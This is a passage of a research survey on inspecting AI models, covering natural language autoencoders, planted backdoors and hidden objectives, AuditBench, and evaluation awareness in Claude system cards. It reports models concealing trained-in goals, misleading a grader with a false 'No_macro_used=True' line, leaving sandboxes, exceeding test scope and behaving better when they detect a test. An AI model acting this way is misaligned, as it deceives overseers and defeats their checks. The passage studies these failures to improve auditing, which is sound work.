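To see how often ordinary NLAs invent things, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions by the Opus 4.6 NLA. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that claims about the theme of a text were right 64% of the time, claims about named people or things 28%, and claims about details 24%. Most false claims were related to the text. For example, a description of a text on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

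Such inventions are unsurprising, because the verbaliser is a complete language model and can add details that usually accompany whatever it has recognised. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry most that it could draw inferences the inspected model never drew. A linear probe has much less capacity to add inferences of its own.

The researchers found two signs that a claim is more likely to be true. True claims recurred more often than false ones in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more. The effect of deletion is too noisy to settle individual cases. They recommend reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to repeated claims, checking facts against the original text, and confirming conclusions with an independent method. For that confirmation, they used attribution graphs, changes to the prompt and searches of the training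 data.

The advice is sensible, but it rests only on measurements of claims about the text. Those measurements can't be used to check claims about what the model is computing, which are the reason to use an NLA. Repetition may also be misleading, since a verbaliser with a systematic bias could make the same mistake at every token.

Training can reduce invented claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used the open model Qwen3-8B and added a reward for verifiably true claims and a penalty for verifiably false ones near the end of training. The descriptions became considerably more accurate, but when the reward was applied throughout training, they became vague instead. The reward covers only claims a judge can check, so it might teach a verbaliser to be careful about facts in the text while still inventing explanations of the model's behaviour.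 *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also judges descriptions claim by claim, but explicitly does not test whether they describe the model's later computation.

### Do the descriptions explain the model's behaviour?

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLAs reveal things that a reader of the text would miss. They asked Qwen3-8B for a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings of each question. The model almost always did better when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text. The activations therefore contained information that the model failed to report when asked. As with a successful probe, this doesn't show that the model used the information.

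Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the NLA's descriptions reveal what caused a model's answer. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the correct answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When it got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether the answer changed, and a judge tried to predict this from the NLA's description. Neither their improvements to the NLA nor training beyond the first 100 rounds raised the score. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. On two other tasks, scores rose early in training and then fell while reconstruction kept improving. One of these tasks was about the methods the model used to solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps.

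Some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes their behaviour. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger even though other tools can detect it, and the researchers don't know whether an NLA would do better.

An NLA also takes a lot of compute to run. It writes around 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This helped when the model was fabricating information over a long passage, because the signal was present at every token. But it made a secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply and averaging diluted it.

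## Do inspection tools find flaws planted on purpose?

To score an inspection tool, researchers need to know what it should find, but nobody knows exactly what an ordinary network has learned. They therefore plant a flaw by training a model to misbehave in a way they have chosen, give the model to investigators who don't know what the flaw is, and count how often a tool leads the investigators to it. For example, if someone had added the sticker detector to the toy classifier on purpose, they could easily check whether an inspector's report mentioned stickers.

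Testing a check on models with planted flaws gives an estimate of its *sensitivity*, the share of flawed models that it flags. The estimates vary widely with how the researchers planted the flaw and how much they told the investigators.

### Hidden triggers in image classifiers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve *trojans*, or backdoors, in the image classifier ResNet-50. Each one links a trigger in the picture to a particular wrong answer. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley face. Four were visual styles that changed the whole image, such as a jaguar's coat. The other four were ordinary objects. For these, the researchers relabelled some photographs that already contained the object, so that the network learned, for example, to call a picture containing a fork a cicada.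 The pasted pictures and styles produced the wrong answer 82 to 100% of the time, and the objects did so 31 to 43% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

The researchers then tried nine methods that produce images without needing examples of the trigger, including several versions of feature visualisation. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trojan and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%. The best method scored 49%. Feature visualisation that adjusts waves instead of pixels, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had recommended, did not convincingly succeed. A version that uses a small network to generate the image did better. Visualising internal units that contributed to the wrong answer worked worse than visualising the output unit for the wrong class, probably because many units together detect a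 trigger.

The most successful methods mostly came from research on adversarial examples. They search for a patch that makes the network give the wrong answer when pasted into ordinary photographs. Such a patch works more like a trojan's trigger than the input that most strongly activates a unit does. But no method reliably helped people find the styles used as triggers. Saliency maps did poorly even though Casper and colleagues tested them on photographs that already contained a pasted trigger. Most of the 16 saliency methods struggled to mark the trigger better than a simple edge detector.

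In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report that one entry in a follow-up contest beat the 49% record. Entrants also had to name four secret object triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Although these triggers worked only 18 to 40% of the time, five entries got 15 of their 20 combined guesses right, and two named all four. Across both rounds, several methods have helped people find every pasted picture and object, but the styles are still hard to find.

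However, these methods had help that an alignment check may not have. They all started from the class that the trigger produces. An inspector who knows that something makes the network output "lawn mower" has much less to search than one who only suspects a flaw. Both entries that named all four triggers also compared the altered network with an unaltered one. Casper and colleagues had warned in 2023 that real flaws may be harder to find than trojans, because training a trojan into a network tends to link the trigger very strongly to the wrong answer.

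### Cues that nobody has mentioned

The participants in those surveys knew that a trigger existed and chose it from a list. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied inspection without that help, as when an engineer checks a network that reads knee X-rays, unaware that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added a false cue (a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

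When an image contained the tag, saliency maps of the flawed networks marked it, but so did maps of the sound networks. The researchers compared each map with an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale of visual similarity where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays, the flawed network's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 and the sound network's 0.46 to 0.61. For dogs, the simple gradient map scored 0.71 for the flawed network and 0.76 for the sound one. A map that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, and no map can highlight the tag if none of the engineer's images contains it.

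The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible false cues and told the rest nothing. SmoothGrad is a saliency method. TCAV measures how strongly a concept supplied by the user affects a class score, and influence ranking lists the training images that most affected an answer. These are the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

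| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, the explanations made people more hesitant about the flawed model, but not enough to reject it. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. TCAV can test only concepts that somebody supplies, so unsurprisingly it worked best for people who knew what to suspect. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

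### A language model with a hidden objective

In an *auditing game*, investigators look for a flaw that someone else has deliberately trained into a model. Marks and colleagues organised the best-known one in 2025, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on invented documents about a study from the University of Oxford. According to these documents, the reward models that score a language model's answers during training all share 52 odd biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to seek high scores from reward models by acting on 47 of these biases, and to conceal that it was doing so.

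In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report that three of the four teams of human investigators found the objective. But a single game with four teams gives only a rough idea of sensitivity, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent that investigates the same model. The agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the data used for the flawed model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect the autoencoder may have worked mainly as a search engine for incriminating documents.

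They repeated the exercise with a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder, both trained only on general text. The investigators were Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, which won if they showed that the model had learned that its habits were documented biases of reward models. With the natural language autoencoder, agents could do this without seeing any training data, which they could not do reliably with earlier tools. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and read descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not what connected them, and it did not reliably raise the win rate.

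The natural language autoencoder also helped agents that could search all the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the first stage of the data, which contained the invented documents. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. They did better than the agents with access to all the data, which mostly searched the later stages.

This is good evidence that a description of activations can help uncover a hidden flaw, but it comes from one model. The result also depended on which layer the researchers read. They chose one just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits but not reward models. The researchers had also extended the earlier marking scheme to give credit for evidence from inside the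 model, because they thought the original scheme undervalued reports that used such evidence. The tool did not significantly increase the number of individual habits that agents found.

### AuditBench

In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues released 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, built to test whether inspection tools work on more than one flaw. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, show up in many answers, while others appear only in particular contexts. For example, some models favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, some give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and some write programs that pass the tests by listing the expected answers.

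The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had supposedly behaved that way. Many of the models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers used an automated attacker to extract confessions and trained the models not to give them. The milder version of this training used only rewritten answers that revealed nothing, while the stronger version also penalised the original confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two versions of the concealment training give the 56 models.

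The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most trials it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any guess matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

Three of the black-box tools change how the agent gets text from the model. The agent can write the beginning of the model's answer (*prefilling*), have the model write the user's next message (*user sampling*), or have the model continue a plain text outside the chat format (*text completion*). The researchers also built a *scaffolded* version of each tool, in which a helper model writes many different inputs, runs them all and returns the results. Petri, another black-box tool, gives the agent transcripts of automated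 test conversations.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Success rates differed widely between models. Across all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder concealment, but in only 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger concealment. On this second group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

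### Why prompting beat reading activations

The scaffolding seems to have mattered more than the black-box techniques themselves, since without it those techniques did no better than chat. Agents that could use plain text completion didn't use it in two thirds of their runs. When they used prefilling, they often started the answer with words the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model applied the techniques for them and covered far more inputs. Text completion also suits models trained on documents, and the scaffolded version succeeded in more than 80% of runs on those models. On models trained on demonstrations, the gains were modest, and they largely disappeared with the stronger concealment.

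The white-box tools tended to reveal a topic rather than a behaviour. For the model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. These features were directly relevant, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't discover the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term *tool-to-agent gap* to describe how a tool can provide the right evidence without helping the agent reach the right conclusion.

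Another likely reason is that the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle read activations from 50 general prompts. A behaviour that appears only with certain users may not show up in those activations, just as the sticker detector stays at zero without a sticker. None of the white-box tools helped agents discover that one model praises Anthropic researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, that model wrote messages in the voice of users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agents investigated and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

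Some tools hindered the agents by producing false leads. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to misconduct that nobody had planted, and the agents spent their time investigating it. The black-box tool Petri had a similar effect. Agents who read its transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as agents who could only chat with it, and many of their questions followed up ideas from the transcripts.

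On models trained on documents with the milder concealment, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. One of these models gives responses that are sceptical of AI regulation when they discuss specific laws. Agents with only chat found this in one of 16 runs, agents with a sparse autoencoder in eight, and agents with an activation oracle in 14. But agents with scaffolded prefilling and agents with text completion each found it in 15. This model was one of twelve that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the result may be too favourable. On models with the stronger concealment, the white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

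For an agent of this kind, asking many varied questions worked better than any of the white-box tools tested, but this doesn't prove that activations contain less information than outputs. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same readings, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. AuditBench also did not include natural language autoencoders.

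### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Researchers call models like these *model organisms*, after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. Results from them may not carry over to ordinary models, partly because training a finished model on one narrow behaviour leaves clear traces. Minder and colleagues found that the difference between a model's activations before and after such training can reveal what the training was about, even on unrelated text. An investigator can therefore look for a concept that is active even though nothing in the conversation mentions it.

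Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether tools also help with behaviours that nobody planted. They searched real users' conversations for surprising answers and changed the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B was explaining a function that picks a random number. The function's inputs were called "max" and "min", but the code didn't use them as the names suggest. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it misstated the range in one of 30.

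They turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a change to the prompt would affect the behaviour. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and the proposed change, then estimated the probability that the answer was yes. The correct answer was yes if the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and no if the difference was at most 15. Some agents could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

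Agents given any of the three tools did no better than agents that only read the conversation, for either of the two models examined. The result was the same with agents based on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and after an overnight search by another model for better prompts and settings. The tools' readings did change the agents' answers, but misleading or incomplete readings offset the improvements. The readings usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. When the change to the prompt did affect the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

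Many researchers use these tools to come up with hypotheses, but the agent in this test received a hypothesis and only had to judge it, so defenders can object that the test excluded the tools' main use. Karvonen and colleagues answer that in the four published cases they examined from the work on natural language autoencoders, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. That weakens the objection, but four cases can't settle it. The researchers also did not allow agents to intervene in the model, because that would come close to running the experiment the agents were supposed to predict. So the result doesn't count against steering or against attribution graphs confirmed by interventions. All the behaviours had causes that someone could find by changing the prompt, while white-box tools are most needed where this is impossible.

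The way researchers plant a flaw also affects which tools find it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined models that other groups had released and found that many had become worse at ordinary conversation. In one collection, the models had learned to answer only yes or no, even when asked for an explanation. An investigator could easily mistake this damage for successful concealment. They retrained 80 of these models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of correct answers alone, which restored much of the lost quality. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

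Wang and colleagues also trained models with biases in medical reasoning, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients, and had an agent audit 163 of them. The agent recovered the racial bias most easily and a bias about age least easily. All three white-box tools helped with the racial bias, while steering made the results for age worse. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less of a bias about women in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. More realistic planted flaws are therefore not always harder to find, so lowering the existing success rates by a fixed amount would not correct them. Wang and colleagues point out that these findings are correlations and that their measures of realism are only proxies.

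### What the success rates say about sensitivity

In AuditBench, one run with the best tool would miss 42 out of 100 flaws like the planted ones. Repeating the run helps less when some flaws are much harder to find than others. If every flaw had a 35.5% chance of being found in each run, ten runs would find a given flaw with a probability of 1 − 0.645¹⁰, or about 99%. If half the flaws had a 70% chance and the other half 1%, the average would still be 35.5%, but ten runs would find almost all of the first half and only about 10% of the second, or 55% overall. The real results are also uneven. With chat alone, agents found the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs on the four models that have it, but found the tendency to agree with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64 runs on four other models.

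The number of behaviours also limits the precision. Suppose a tool always finds 5 of the 14 behaviours and never the other 9. Even if the 14 were a random sample of all possible flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the share it can find would run from about 13% to 65%. More runs on the same models would not narrow this interval.

AuditBench is easier than a real check in that the agent knows a flaw exists and gets ten guesses, but harder in that the agent has to name the behaviour, while a real check might only need to flag the model for further investigation. All 56 models have a planted flaw, so the success rates don't measure *false alarms*, cases in which a tool flags a sound model. An agent would not be penalised for reporting a flaw in every model. The false confessions under honesty steering and the saliency maps that marked an unused tag suggest that false alarms could be common.

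Researchers could also plant only flaws that they could think of, train into a model and describe to a judge, so the flaws are not a random sample of what training might produce by accident. The AuditBench models were trained to deny their hidden behaviour, which is different from recognising a check and behaving well throughout it, as a deceptive model might. A high success rate would therefore be weak evidence that a tool can find unfamiliar kinds of flaw. But if a tool misses planted flaws, a developer has little reason to rely on it when it finds no others.

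## What have inspections before release established?

Developers inspecting a model before release have no answer key like AuditBench's, so they can only check a reading of the model's internals against other evidence. Anthropic describes such inspections in its *system cards*, the testing reports it publishes with new models. These are a developer's accounts of its own models, and outsiders can't repeat the white-box parts without access to the weights or activations. Much of the work is about whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

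### Suppressing signs of a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5

By Anthropic's own measures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's most aligned model when it came out in 2025, but it often recognised when it was being tested. According to Fortune (2025), outside testers at Apollo Research could not rule out that this partly explained the low rates of deception they measured.

Anthropic examined how Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations changed during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger. These features were active on a series of emails that the researchers had written to trick the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed the features by steering, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. Anthropic's *Claude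 Sonnet 4.5 system card* covers the effects of this suppression on *honeypots* (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave) and on longer audit conversations.

The weights and the scenarios stayed the same, so where misbehaviour rose, the model's good behaviour had partly depended on whatever the researchers suppressed. That is stronger evidence than a correlation between good behaviour and remarks about tests. It is less clear what they suppressed, because a feature for suspicious content is also useful outside tests, such as when a model reads a fraudulent email. Suppressing it may make the model easier to fool as well as less aware of tests, and either change could increase misbehaviour in a scenario built on trickery. Suppressing unrelated features can show whether steering simply damages the model, but it can't separate these two explanations.

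The experiment also did not measure how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in real use, because the scenarios were extreme and nobody released the altered model. If misbehaviour had not increased, that would have been only mildly reassuring, because other features might also carry information about tests.

### Unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it suspected a test, so anyone reading its output could notice. When auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026, Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to look for signs that the model was aware of being tested but did not say so.

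Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test of whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle. The model learns that Kyle is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined, and it never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But the NLA's descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, had the NLA describe the activations, and had a language model grade the descriptions. They counted a transcript as aware if even one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

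For comparison, the researchers applied the method to 50 conversations from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It flagged two, both about designing evaluations, and they took this 4% as a rough noise level. Measured awareness was above 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations they examined, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Spoken awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail evaluation.

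An evaluation just above the 5% threshold may not differ from ordinary use, because two flags in 50 conversations are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The one-in-50 rule also magnifies small errors. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test in one description out of 1,000, and the errors were independent, the rule would flag about 5% of all transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Errors that occur equally often everywhere would also appear in the comparison group, but some may be specific to tests. For example, multiple-choice questions look like an exam, so the verbaliser could add "benchmark" to its description even if Opus 4.6 had not made that connection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it hard to design a grader that distinguishes a reference to a test from a description of the task's format.

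The method can also miss a model's awareness of being tested. On the blackmail evaluation, it found less of this awareness than the model had expressed in writing. The 50 tokens came from responses thousands of tokens long, so they rarely fell on the relevant passage, but even the descriptions of tokens near that passage did not mention a test.

Nobody can observe what the model represents about its situation, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect it. They computed a steering direction from the difference between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this direction to the activations raised the model's measured awareness of being tested, and subtracting the direction lowered it. They also had Claude make the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic. For example, it turned an exam question about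 identifying a chemical into a request from someone who had just made the chemical in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These checks make it likely that the NLA was detecting a real signal about tests. They don't give the percentages an absolute meaning, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare evaluations or conditions. The readings also can't show whether awareness of being tested changed what Opus 4.6 did, since the model might have declined to blackmail Kyle anyway.

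Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would be simpler, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the question could prompt the model to combine clues it had not combined before, and that a deceptive model might lie. They accept that other white-box methods, such as linear probes, might work as well.

### Tracing a fault to the training data

In the same audit, the researchers could check one finding against something outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

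They then examined five transcripts, each with a different language. In every one, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to treat small clues as evidence of the user's native language. The researchers suspected the cause was training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

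Here the tool pointed to a specific claim that could have been false, and a check of the training data confirmed it. That is more convincing than a description that merely sounds plausible. Proving that those examples caused the behaviour would take a further experiment, such as training without them. The check required access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

Another case involved possible dishonesty. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but not planned to deceive. An attribution graph also supported the view that the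 model had worked out the answer early. Features for "ends in 91" were active while it read the question and later outweighed the tool's result. The conclusion that it had not planned to deceive is less certain, because it relies on the absence of earlier references to deception in descriptions that are known to be incomplete.

### When written reasoning leaves something out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. This works only if the reasoning mentions what influences the answer. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, Anthropic found a case where the reasoning left this out. The instructions for a programming task forbade macros, a kind of shortcut in code. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and presented the line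 as a way to mislead it, but the model's written output mentioned neither the grader nor this purpose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a simpler version with Opus 4.6. They asked for a random odd number but included a hidden instruction indicating that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the instruction, it always gave an odd one. The researchers then steered the model as they had with the rabbit couplet, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions. The model gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than when they steered in a random direction. The reward information that the NLA described therefore influenced the answer, although the model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle.

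*Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, reports that representations of rule-breaking, concealment and manipulation were regularly active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals but did not consider the remaining risk negligible.

Training may have contributed to the gap. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic accidentally trained both Mythos and Claude Opus 4.7 on the content of their written reasoning. If training penalises a model for writing "this looks like a test", the model may stop writing it while still responding to the signs of a test. The article raises the possibility that the accidental training taught the models to produce reasoning that looks good to a monitor.

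However, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests in its written reasoning significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

The written reasoning of OpenAI's models still seems to be informative about how they interpret tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations in real programming work. The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5% of real cases. Surprisingly, they did worse in the test than in real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their success in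 the test seemed to depend most on what they thought it was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the purpose, but 22.8% of the time when it described the test as one of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material.

Hsu and Arnesen could see this pattern because the models wrote down their guesses. The remaining test runs are harder to interpret, since a model whose reasoning doesn't mention a test may have failed to detect the signs of one or detected them without writing so. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that evaluation awareness always makes a model look safer.

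### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

Anthropic's later models gave more signs of evaluation awareness. *Overview*, another third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that the model privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of audit transcripts. For later models, Anthropic had an investigator with white-box tools review each transcript and a judge score the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong user cheema (2026), collects the results. They are shown here with the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off environment for running programs. The sandbox figures are from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger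 bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) and are based on more than 1,800 scenarios.

| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more for evaluation awareness | Scenarios in which the model went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. Anthropic reports that both expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mythos 5.2's low sandbox figure, like Sonnet 4.5's good results, may therefore partly reflect awareness of being tested. Awareness probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because Mythos 5.1 left the sandbox six times as often as Opus 5.5 despite having almost the same awareness score. This comparison is only suggestive,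 since the awareness scores and sandbox figures come from different tests.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the behaviour of Mythos 5.2, or in which direction. The complaint is fair. A score of 6 requires a connection between awareness and a choice, but the connection is a judge's reading of what the tools returned, and such readings did not help the agents that Karvonen and colleagues tested to identify causes. The 43% may therefore partly reflect how readily the judge makes connections.

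*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an outside experiment posted on LessWrong, measured the effect directly. It placed models in a honeypot where they could cheat on a task, with and without an opening line that called the environment a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work within days, in one environment, and calls it very tentative. Still, this black-box test answers a question that the white-box score leaves open, at least for an explicit cue.

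A cue the model finds for itself may have a different effect, and an experimenter can't remove a cue that nobody has identified. Suppressing the internal representation, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, avoids that difficulty but makes it unclear what else is being suppressed. The two methods have different weaknesses, so agreement between them would be more convincing than either result alone. Redwood Research argues that developers should also measure how well a model could evade an audit, because a model that recognises audits and can hide its aims would probably pass.

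### How much the overall judgement rests on inspection

Inspection findings have influenced what Anthropic investigates, but they are a small part of its published case that a model is safe to release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight main claims about misalignment. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, and unknown to Anthropic, is very unlikely. Four arguments support it:

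- experience with earlier models
- experience with training processes deliberately designed to be adversarial
- the particular training that the current models received
- the alignment assessment, which includes behavioural tests as well as white-box work

Other claims concern whether monitoring and similar safeguards would limit the harm from a misaligned model. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Readers can't tell from the report's structure how much the conclusion would change without the white-box evidence.

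Anthropic has raised its risk rating because of what models did in tests. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Mythos 5 "very low". In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported on its tests of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were switched off. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The incidents show that the assessment before release left Anthropic more confident than it was a few months later, but they don't prove the June rating wrong, because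 that rating concerned catastrophic harm.

Mythos 5.2 also received a "low" rating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data for its risk categories and then decides largely by feel.

AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model underlying Fable and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Such testers can study behaviour by giving the model tasks, but they can read its activations only if the developer lets them. Other reviewers have only the documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and assesses how transparent and verifiable the cards are. A review like this can find a missing number or an unclear definition, such as those cheema objects to, but it can't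 test whether a feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" represents that.

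## How could inspection be used to sign off on a distilled model?

Unlike the models in those system cards, a distilled model may have a trusted counterpart to compare it with. A developer can examine a slow system thoroughly, come to trust it, and then train a fast student to imitate it. To sign off on the student, the developer needs to know whether imitation preserved what made the teacher trustworthy. Much of the thinking about this comes from work on a scheme that distils a model repeatedly, with each version helping to train the next.

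### Iterated amplification

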